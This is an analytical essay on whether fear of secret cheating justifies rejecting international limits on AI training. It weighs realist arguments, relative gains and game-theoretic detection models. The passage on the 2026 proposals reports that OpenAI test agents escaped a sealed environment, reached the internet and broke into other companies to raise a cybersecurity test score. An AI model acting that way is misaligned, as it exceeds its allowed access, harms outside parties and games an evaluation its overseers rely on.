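# Fear of cheating as an objection to international limits on AI development

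## The objection and the limits it is aimed at

International limits on AI development are proposed agreements under which states would ban, cap, slow or declare the training of the most capable AI systems. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not signed any. A common objection is the fear of cheating, meaning that a state deliberately breaks an agreement, usually in secret, while claiming to keep it. A rival could accept a limit, continue development in secret, and overtake the state that complied.

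The objection comes from realism, a school of international relations that starts from the premise that no authority above states can enforce their promises. Realists call this condition anarchy, though they don't mean disorder. If a state breaks a treaty, no higher authority can punish it the way a court can seize the property of a firm that breaks a contract. Other states have to notice the breach, agree on what happened and decide that acting is in their interest. Realists accept that states keep many agreements, but expect a state to keep one only while it suits that state or while others can punish a breach severely enough to deter it. A government that thinks AI will determine which state is strongest has an obvious motive to exempt itself from the limits.

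Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows.

1. A state can train a powerful AI system in secret.
2. Know-how spreads and improves, so a cheater needs less and less hardware to reach a given capability.
3. Outsiders cannot see what a piece of software can do, even when they know that it exists.
4. A government that means to keep its word may still fail to hold its own firms to the limit.
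5. Inspection cannot close these gaps at a price that states will pay in money, secrecy and sovereignty.
6. The cheater would reach a decisive capability, one that lets it dominate the others, before they could respond.
7. A limit therefore harms whoever keeps it, and a prudent state should refuse to sign.

A government can raise this objection without being certain that its rival would cheat, as long as it could not detect the cheating and would lose everything if it wrongly trusted the rival. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so two governments that would both prefer a limit may both refuse it because neither can rule out the other's bad faith.

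The objection largely holds even if some of its premises are false. If satellites found every large data centre, a cheater might still manage with a small one. Firms could also commit an involuntary breach, one that their government did not order and could not prevent, without any state being dishonest. The objection depends more on the claim that cheating could produce a decisive capability. If a cheater gained only a modest edge before the other states found out, those states could withdraw from the agreement and catch up, and secret cheating would be a nuisance of the kind that states have tolerated in other treaties.

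### How developers train an AI system

The first three premises rest on facts about how developers build AI systems. A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start as random numbers. A computer runs text through the network, measures how badly it predicted each next word, nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the network further on tasks that a program or a person can score, such as writing code that has to pass tests, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

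The main inputs are data, methods and a great deal of arithmetic on specialised chips. Engineers call the arithmetic compute and count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. The total for a training run is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on the arithmetic that AI needs. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% of full speed perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. One thousand would take about 1,000 days to do the same. How large a hidden site must be therefore depends on both the size of the training run and how long the cheater is willing to wait.

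Most proposals for limits target hardware because chips are physical objects, they draw a lot of electricity, and few firms can make the best ones. Methods, by contrast, are ideas, and they spread through published papers, people who change employers, and stolen files. When methods improve, the same capability takes less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Training a model may take a large data centre and months of work, but it produces a file of weights that a thief can copy in a tiny fraction of that time, and the copy works exactly as well. Whoever holds the copy still needs chips to run the system, though far fewer than it took to train.

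### The kinds of limit

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement forbids training or requires a developer to declare it. It has the advantage of being a number, but it measures the compute used in training rather than the capabilities that make a model dangerous, and algorithmic progress keeps making compute a less reliable guide to capability. Under a declaration rule, developers report their large training runs, perhaps with the location, hardware and purpose, and other parties check the reports. A state would cheat by omitting or misdescribing a run, so inspectors have to look for undeclared sites as well as visit the declared ones.

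A research ban targets methods, and might prohibit work on making training more efficient or on AI systems that design other AI systems. This would close the loophole that algorithmic progress creates in a compute threshold, but inspectors would have to police ideas and small experiments, which need no conspicuous building. Other proposals would ban a result, whatever the method. In 2025, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The signatories, more than 50,000 by the AI Safety Newsletter's count, wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Enforcing such a ban would require someone to judge how close a given system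 was to superintelligence, and the objection assumes that outsiders cannot assess software.

The mildest proposal is to slow the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), stressing that it would not halt training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each generation of models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A slower pace is easier to accept than a ban because everybody keeps building, but it is also harder to define. A party that went somewhat faster than agreed could plausibly claim an honest disagreement over measurement.

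### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the objection its best-known form in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people, while he puts the Iraqi dead at 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI begins to speed up its own development.

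He concludes from this that governments will not take the dangers of AI seriously enough to want a treaty until they believe in its power. By then, he argues, they will also believe that a rival a few months ahead could stay ahead for good, which will tempt them to cheat. He therefore calls a safety treaty "fanciful" and considers "breakout", a rapid move from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability, too easy for an arms control equilibrium to hold.

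Aschenbrenner gives much of his reasoning in a footnote about nuclear arms control. American and Soviet negotiators of the 1980s agreed to deep cuts, he notes, but each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons. If one side had started a crash programme to build more, the other could still have destroyed the cheater, so cheating would have gained little. An agreement to hold no nuclear weapons would be different, because the first state to build a few would be stronger than every other state. He argues that AI resembles the second case, and that limits agreed during rapid technological change have the same weakness. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers signed after the First World War, as an example.

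Aschenbrenner's argument is conditional. If a lead of mere months would give a decisive advantage, he argues, stable disarmament in AI is about as hard as stable nuclear disarmament to zero. He supports the condition with analogies and a scenario, which is perhaps all anyone could do in 2024. His account of how China might catch up raises a separate difficulty. He thinks that improvements in method contribute at least half of AI progress, that a person could convey the essential recipe in an hour's call, and that poor security at American laboratories made it close to trivial for China to steal the recipe or the weights themselves. If so, the leading state is exposed to theft whether or not it signs an agreement. That is a reason to guard laboratories, and it counts against a limit only to the extent that the limit makes what is stolen more valuable.

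He objects to an agreement between near equals while the race is still open, but he would accept limits later. He wants the United States and its allies to first build a lead of about two years and use part of it to work on safety. They would then offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting rules against proliferation. The United States would use its power to enforce those rules.

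Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China favours international rules for two reasons: it intends to break them while law-abiding states obey, and it is behind, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that arms control between hostile powers must fail for political reasons. They add that AI gives inspectors nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change in inventory. States compete over chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which, in Dodge and Hochberg's view, is suited to inspections or ceilings.

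Their remedy is hard to reconcile with that last claim. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and they think proper controls could preserve the Western hold on these inputs for up to ten years. If a government can keep hardware from a rival for a decade, hardware is to some degree controllable. They could fairly answer that a supplier can refuse a sale from its own side of the border, whereas counting a rival's chips requires getting inside the rival's buildings. But they also document serious gaps in the existing controls, which are as much a problem for their own policy as for any treaty. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers that held restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services.

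Their evidence about China's intentions is necessarily indirect, since there is no agreement for China to break. They point to its conduct under trade agreements and to German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. They acknowledge, however, that the other parties knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to do anything about it. The German case therefore supports the realist point about enforcement but does little to show that secret cheating is what ruins agreements.

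Anthropic raises the objection even though it would like to be able to slow down. Its report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, appeared on 4 June 2026 and concerns recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that the length of task AI systems could reliably finish alone was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. People still chose which problems to work on, and some outsiders were skeptical of the report, as reflected in the title of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The more of the research AI systems do, the less time a cheater may need to turn a small secret lead into a large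 one. However, Anthropic expects that fully automated development would go as fast as the supply of compute and the discovery of better methods allowed, so a state able to limit a rival's hardware would keep some control over the rival's pace.

Favaro and Clark accept most of the objection's technical case. They write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that the inputs have many other uses, and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, because whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. They treat detecting a breach as a lower standard than verifying compliance, but say even detection is much harder than with other technologies. They also warn that a slowdown that merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

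Yet Anthropic concludes that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and it expects that it would slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its disagreement with Dodge and Hochberg is therefore mostly about the fifth premise. They think inspection will always fail because of the technology and the regimes involved. Anthropic treats workable inspection as something nobody has developed yet, and cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a class of missiles, as proof that rivals can build inspection systems. It concedes that such systems, and the trust they require, took decades to build, and that AI will not allow that much time. A credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and somebody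 to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. As a leading developer, Anthropic would gain if its competitors held back. Its concession about concealment therefore carries more weight, because it weakens the case for the option Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic's position also exposes a gap in the objection. The objection concludes that a limit harms whoever keeps it by comparing being cheated with competing freely. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both think competing freely could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. The worse free competition could turn out, the more risk of being cheated a state could reasonably accept to avoid it.

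### The proposals of 2026

Until mid-2026, much of this debate was about hypothetical treaties. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into two or more other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

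A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it by the time Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself, according to the text that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They gave the same reason that realists give, which is that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

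Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He had thought talk of a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He changed his mind because of the OpenAI incident and a sharp acceleration in AI progress since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's part in building AI. Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators standing access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei calls for coordination with authoritarian states only "to the extent this is possible" and notes how hard it is to verify compliance. Fear of cheating thus shapes even an advocate's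 proposal, which is vaguest about the step that relies on China keeping its word, while the domestic measures can begin now.

The same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that within two days China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Dodge and Hochberg hold nearly the reverse view, that China wants limits in order to close the gap. Sceptics in each country suspect the other of using limits to gain an advantage, and both have some grounds for it. China does trail in chips, and leading American advocates of a slowdown do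 want to keep it behind.

Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments agreed on an official dialogue about AI during President Trump's visit to China in May. The dialogue seemed likely to end what *China-US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, described as a two-year freeze. Sceptics told Semafor that month that such talks could backfire. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and set the next round of the dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

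None of these steps caps or slows the training of AI systems or opens it to inspection. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That reason is not about cheating, and a government that cares above all about its lead might reject a limit even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

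## Fear of cheating and concern over relative gains

A government may also reject a limit because it worries about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. Suppose a limit makes two countries safer but also lets the weaker one catch up. The stronger country gains in absolute terms but loses in relative terms, so it may refuse to sign even if it trusts the other completely. Unlike fear of cheating, this concern applies even if everyone keeps the agreement.

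### Two obstacles to cooperation

In the 1980s, Robert Keohane and other liberal institutionalists, a school of political scientists, tried to show that self-interested states could cooperate without a world government. They accepted the realists' main premises, treated cheating as the biggest obstacle to cooperation, and used the prisoner's dilemma as their standard model. They argued that international institutions could deter cheating by exposing breaches early and by giving each state future dealings it would not want to lose.

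Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), replied that the institutionalists had misread realism. They took anarchy to mean that nobody can enforce a contract between states. For realists it also means that nobody can prevent a war, so a state has to consider how its partner might use the gains from a deal even if both comply with it. Grieco quotes Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist, who wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" Waltz warned that if two states split a gain two to one, the one with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

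Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that every state fears falling behind, whether or not it also hopes to pull ahead. A treaty that divides the gains evenly can satisfy two governments that each want only to avoid gaining less than the other, but no treaty can satisfy both if each insists on gaining more.

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, lists concern over relative gains and fear of cheating as the two things that inhibit cooperation. He considers the possible institutionalist reply that states that cannot cheat each other have no reason to fear each other, so solving the problem of cheating would solve both. He answers that a gap in gains can still become a military advantage, which a state can use for coercion or attack without having broken any agreement.

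Mearsheimer also cites evidence that governments care about relative gains even when they hardly worry about cheating. Stephen Krasner found that states were remarkably unconcerned about cheating in international communications but deeply worried about relative gains. Michael Mastanduno found that concern over relative gains also shaped American policy towards Japan on a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Japan was an ally, and Mearsheimer concedes that the United States had little to fear from it militarily, so a government's desire for its own firms to win may explain these cases better than a military motive.

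Keohane admitted that he had made a major mistake in underemphasising how states divide the gains from cooperation. Keohane and Martin (1995) nevertheless called the question of relative gains muddled. In a passage quoted in a political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), they defended institutions as a source of information and more credible commitments. Information and credible commitments mostly help against cheating. They also thought that institutions give states focal points for coordination, which might help states agree on how to divide the gains, but this offers much less than institutions offer against cheating.

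Mearsheimer also complains that scholars have produced little evidence of cooperation failing because of cheating. He directs this at the institutionalists, whose theory makes cheating the central problem, but it is an equal problem for anyone who opposes AI limits mainly because rivals cheat. However, much of the research he reviews concerns trade and other economic matters. In military affairs he accepts that there is a "special peril of defection", Charles Lipson's phrase, because new weapons can shift the balance of power fast enough for a cheater to inflict a decisive defeat. He still thinks states can overcome both the fear of cheating and the concern over relative gains. In his view, the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War because the terms roughly reflected the distribution of power and satisfied concerns about cheating.

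### A test that separates them

To distinguish fear of cheating from concern over relative gains, one can ask whether a state would still refuse an agreement if compliance were perfectly visible and guaranteed. If it would sign, its objection was fear of cheating. If it would still refuse, even though the agreement would leave it better off than no agreement, its objection is probably about relative gains. A state may also refuse for a third reason, which is that the agreement is bad for it. The test requires guaranteed compliance as well as visibility because a state might see its rival break an agreement and still be unable to respond in time.

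Grieco proposed a formula for how a state values an agreement, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines:

value to the state = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

The number k measures how much the state minds a gap in gains. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own gain. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose that states A and B are considering two agreements, and that having no agreement is worth 0 to each. The units are arbitrary.

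| | Balanced agreement | Lopsided agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gains if both comply | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 30 |
| Gains if B cheats | A −40, B 30 | B cannot cheat |
| Chance that B cheats | 25% | 0% |

If A does not mind gaps at all, its expected gain from the balanced agreement is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, so it refuses. If B's compliance were guaranteed, A would sign because it would gain 10. A would also sign without a guarantee if inspection reduced the chance of cheating to below 20%.

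In the lopsided agreement nobody can cheat, and A is certain to gain 10 while B gains 30. But if A gives the gap between their gains full weight (k = 1), the agreement is worth 10 − (30 − 10) = −10 to A, and A refuses. Better inspection would not change this, because the chance of cheating is already zero. A would sign if B transferred 4 units of its gain to A. A would then gain 14 and B 26, making the agreement worth 14 − (26 − 14) = 2 to A.

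A payment could also help with the balanced agreement. An advance payment of 3 units from B would more than cover A's expected loss of 2.5. But A would still face a one in four chance of being cheated, and no payment would be enough if A stood to lose its independence.

Lieshout points out that the formula does not quite match what Grieco wrote. According to Grieco, a state will decline an agreement if it believes its partner will gain more. Yet under the formula, with k = 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 values the agreement at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is just enough for it to sign. The formula seems preferable to me, since states do sometimes accept a smaller share.

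His more important criticism is that Grieco leaves out what happens without an agreement. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. The same reasoning applies to AI if unrestrained competition could end in disaster. If A and B would each lose 15 units by racing, A would be better off accepting the lopsided agreement, which it values at −10.

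The test also distinguishes some of the positions in the AI debate. Anthropic's willingness to slow down depends on verification, so its main worry is cheating. Trump would want to preserve American leadership even if compliance were guaranteed. But a government that wants to stay ahead may say it fears cheating, because accusing a rival of bad faith sounds better than admitting its real reason. It may then keep finding fault with inspection however good it becomes.

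### When a gap in gains matters

Grieco's formula includes a dislike of gaps but does not explain where it comes from. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) used a simple game-theoretic model to derive this dislike from the constraints states face. The blog post on absolute and relative gains compares this with how economists study firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and explain differences in its behaviour by the market it is in.

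In Powell's account, a gap in gains matters when a state can later turn it into force. When the likely losses from war are low enough to make attacking tempting, a state that gains less today may lose much more later, so it turns down agreements that would otherwise benefit it. If those losses are too high for war to be worth starting, the same state, with the same basic aims, can accept a smaller share and still come out ahead.

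Mearsheimer objects that Powell gives no historical examples and no way to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He accepts that nuclear weapons are defensive when each side can destroy the other, but notes that the superpowers still competed intensely and cared greatly about relative gains. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains.

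For AI, Powell's condition is close to the one Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. If a lead in AI would let a state disarm or coerce its rival, it is dangerous to be cheated, and also dangerous to enter an agreement that both sides keep but that gives the rival the lead. Both dangers are smaller if nuclear deterrence would survive such a lead. The claim that AI could be decisive therefore supports two separate objections to a limit, and evidence against that claim would weaken both.

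Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. If two of ten equal states sign an agreement that gives A 10 units and B 12, A falls 2 units behind B but moves 10 units ahead of the other eight. A would therefore be worse off if it refused the agreement in order to hold B back. A threatened state can also find allies more easily when there are more states. Snidal accepts that relative gains can block cooperation when there are only two states, because there are no others to move ahead of. He makes a similar concession for small groups and for groups whose members are very unequal.

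Grieco and Mearsheimer both think that Snidal's model excludes the problem by assumption. It treats the gains from cooperation as proportional to the size of the states involved and has the partners share them equally. Mearsheimer argues that this essentially rules out gaps between the partners' gains. But even if Snidal is right, his argument gives little reassurance about AI, because two states lead the field and their hardware is far from equal. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

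### How the obstacles and their remedies interact

Successful cheating is a relative gain, because the cheater moves ahead while the compliant party stands still or falls back. A state that cares about relative gains will therefore be more afraid of being cheated. In the balanced agreement above, A would accept up to a 20% chance of being cheated if it cared only about its own gains. If it also cares about relative gains, with k = 1, being cheated is worth −40 − 70 = −110 to A, and it will sign only if the chance is below about 8%.

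Lopsided terms can also encourage cheating, because a state that has accepted a permanent disadvantage has more to gain from a secret breach than one that is content with its share. An agreement with such terms may therefore need more inspection.

The remedies still differ. Inspection lowers the chance of cheating, or at least gives the victim earlier warning. Closing a gap in gains takes more balanced terms or a side payment, meaning compensation from the party that gains more. Grieco gives European examples. Britain, France, Ireland and Italy came to believe that West Germany was gaining disproportionately from the Economic and Monetary Union of the 1970s, and studies he cites blame this for its breakdown. Its successor, the European Monetary System, had more balanced terms, and special subsidies helped attract Italy and Ireland. Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development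 bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. These payments were meant to make honest cooperation more attractive to the partner that expected to gain less.

In an AI agreement, the two kinds of remedy could conflict. Chips are an obvious thing for the United States to offer China, which has far fewer. American rules issued in January 2026 would already let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do. According to AI Frontiers, that could mean as many as 2 million sales and a major boost for Chinese companies. Washington did not offer those sales in return for a limit. If it did, the boost might persuade China to sign, but inspectors would have to track every additional chip, and any they lost track of could become hidden capacity. A share of the medical or commercial benefits of AI would be safer to give, though China might not consider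 it enough compensation for staying behind.

### Two arguments from 2026

Dodge and Hochberg say China would want a treaty because it means to cheat and because it is behind. Only the first reason is a fear of cheating. Guaranteed Chinese compliance would remove it, but the second reason would remain to the extent that a treaty let China catch up lawfully. Dodge and Hochberg blur the distinction somewhat when they describe China trying to speed up while everyone else slows down, because speeding up would also be cheating if the treaty bound China to slow down.

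Dodge and Hochberg's second reason is a good argument against a common ceiling on compute, but a much weaker one against proportional cuts. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. Under a common ceiling of 50 units, the United States would have to give up half its compute while China could increase its own fivefold, so the American lead could vanish without either country breaking the rules. If both countries instead cut their compute by half, they would have 50 units and 5, and the ratio would stay at ten to one.

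Dodge and Hochberg also predict that China will join an agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. This is a stronger claim than Grieco's, since a defensive positionalist could accept terms that kept it from falling further behind. If they are right about China, and the United States insists on an advantage too, no terms could satisfy both. But their evidence mainly concerns whether China keeps agreements, and a poor record of compliance does not show what terms a government would accept.

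Proportional cuts would run into the opposite objection. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib warned that China would not agree to a deal that put it permanently in second place. They had argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that collaboration was the rational American response after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of recent American reasoning models.

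Inspections could not meet that objection. Guaranteeing that the United States would comply might even strengthen it, because China would be more certain to remain second if both sides reliably kept the deal. Compensation also has limits. The blog post on relative gains cites R. Harrison Wagner in arguing that when two states divide a fixed good, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other. First place in AI is such a good because the two countries cannot both hold it, although the United States could pay China to accept second place or let the lead narrow until it hardly mattered.

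Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat would lower the value to China of having no agreement, the factor that Lieshout found missing from Grieco's account. Terms that China would otherwise reject would then look more acceptable. The threat would not make those terms fairer, however, and a government that signed under pressure would have an additional reason to cheat later.

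## When the risk of being cheated makes refusal rational

Most treaties give some party a reason to cheat, and governments still sign them. Whether a government should refuse depends on how much it would lose by being cheated, how much it would gain if both sides complied, and how likely each outcome is. Game theorists work this out from four payoffs, the values a state places on each possible outcome of an agreement with one other state.

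| Payoff | This state | The other state | Outcome under an AI limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | cheats | complies | It develops the forbidden AI alone |
| R (reward) | complies | complies | Both hold back |
| P (punishment) | cheats | cheats | Both race |
| S (sucker's payoff) | complies | cheats | Its rival develops the forbidden AI alone |

The payoffs include everything a government cares about, not only power. Lipson (1984) points out in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* that a player who feels ethically obliged to keep promises has different payoffs and is therefore playing a different game.

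### Temptation and fear

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a state is to cheat while its partner complies. The next best is for both to comply, then for both to cheat, and the worst is to comply while its partner cheats. Each state therefore does better by cheating, whatever its partner does. As a result both cheat, although both would prefer that both complied. If they play only once, trust doesn't help, since a state that is certain its partner will comply still does better by cheating.

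The stag hunt puts R above T. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story, a group of hunters can catch a stag and eat well if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets the rabbit, which he likes less than a share of the stag, and the others get nothing. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to disarmament in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Each state would most like everyone to disarm. Its second choice is to stay armed while others disarm, its third is an arms race, and its last is to be disarmed while others are armed.

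In a stag hunt, no hunter wants to exploit the others, but the fear that someone will leave can be enough to ruin the hunt. Jervis notes that a hunter may suspect that another does not understand the situation, cannot resist chasing a rabbit, or doubts a third. If he voices this suspicion, the others become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave first. Two governments that both prefer a limit on AI development face the same danger.

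How sure a state needs to be follows from the payoffs. If p is the probability that the other state complies, complying is worth pR + (1 − p)S and cheating is worth pT + (1 − p)P. In a stag hunt, complying is at least as good when

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the state should comply if it is at least 50% sure that its partner will. If S falls to −8, it needs to be 90% sure. The threshold rises because complying while the partner cheats now does the state much more harm, even though the partner is no more dishonest and cheating is no more tempting than before.

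A government may also fail to consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. He concluded that Britain should build.

### The cost of being cheated

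Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the strongest force driving states into unwanted competition. He also thought that international life is not worse than it is because states are much harder to destroy than people. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may take a rabbit rather than keep hunting a stag with his companions, even if he trusts them. A well-fed hunter can wait, and a state that can survive being cheated can likewise see what its partner does before deciding how to respond.

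Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars show the difference. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could stay out of minor wars and revolutions on the Continent and wait for an aggressor to reveal himself before stopping him. Austria had strong powers all around it and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed himself. It therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, and Britain rejected that claim.

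Americans disagreed in a similar way about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while its advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. Much of the disagreement over AI limits is about how far a country could fall behind and still recover.

Jervis argued that cooperation is most likely when being cheated would not harm a state greatly but the agreement's collapse would in the long run. Lipson thought such situations were more common in economic affairs than in security. If a country secretly subsidises its steelmakers, foreign competitors lose orders, but their governments can impose tariffs once they find out. A state that loses its ability to defend itself may have no chance to respond. Lipson observed that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, cannot explain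 this difference, because states cooperate extensively on economic matters under the same anarchy.

Security agreements are also harder to monitor. Opponents of SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, stressed that compliance would be difficult to check. Lipson attributed this to the characteristics of particular weapons, the treaty's provisions and the limits of surveillance without inspectors on the ground. He also noticed that the superpowers found it harder to cooperate on nuclear strategy as each grew more afraid of a surprise attack, which was when they most needed to cooperate.

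An AI limit could resemble either kind of agreement. If a cheater gained a better commercial product for a year, its victims would be in roughly the same position as the steelmakers. If the cheater gained the power to disarm them, the limit would be an extreme case of a security agreement.

### How long a breach can go unnoticed

States usually deal with each other more than once, so a cheater has to consider what it will lose later. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of retaliation can make compliance worthwhile. But the retaliation must be prompt, as Lipson notes of tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

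To see how much delay the arrangement can bear, suppose that two states face the same choice in every period, and that each will comply until it discovers a breach and then race for good. Future payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. A state that always complies gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If the other state notices and reacts only after k periods, a cheater collects T for k periods and P from then on:

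[(1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP] / (1 − δ)

Compliance is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side rises with the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side shrinks with every period of delay. With R = 3 and P = 1, the longest tolerable delays are these:

| Temptation (T) | δᵏ must be at least | Longest delay if δ = 0.9 | Longest delay if δ = 0.99 |
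|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 68 periods |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2 periods | 25 periods |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 period | 11 periods |

At a discount factor of 0.9, raising T, the payoff from cheating, from 5 to 20 cuts the tolerable delay in detecting it from six periods to one. Inspectors who take six periods to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough when T is 5 but far too slow when it is 20.

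The delay k lasts until the cheater stops gaining, so it includes both the time another party needs to become confident enough of the breach to act and the time countermeasures then need to take effect. Finding a hidden data centre by satellite within a month does little good if governments then take two years to agree on a response. The calculation also keeps T constant, but an AI developer's advantage might grow with each month of its head start. In that case, even the delays in the table would be too long.

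S does not appear in the condition, because the victim's loss is not a cost to the cheater. It matters to the state deciding whether to sign. Compared with racing from the start, that state gains R − P in every period if its partner complies, and loses P − S in each of the k periods before it reacts if its partner cheats. Signing is worthwhile if

p / (1 − p) ≥ (1 − δᵏ)(P − S) / (R − P)

If S is −20, the discount factor is 0.9 and the delay is six periods, the state needs to be 83% sure that its partner will comply. If the delay is one period, 51% is enough. Faster detection deters cheating and reduces how much the state needs to trust its partner.

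Jervis recommended inspection for much the same reason. He conceded that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a partner will not turn aggressive later, but it relieves immediate worries and gives warning. He also recommended splitting one large transaction into small ones, so that neither side can gain or lose much from a single breach. For example, two governments might start by declaring their large training runs and accept a cap only after some years of accurate declarations.

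### When the first breach is the last

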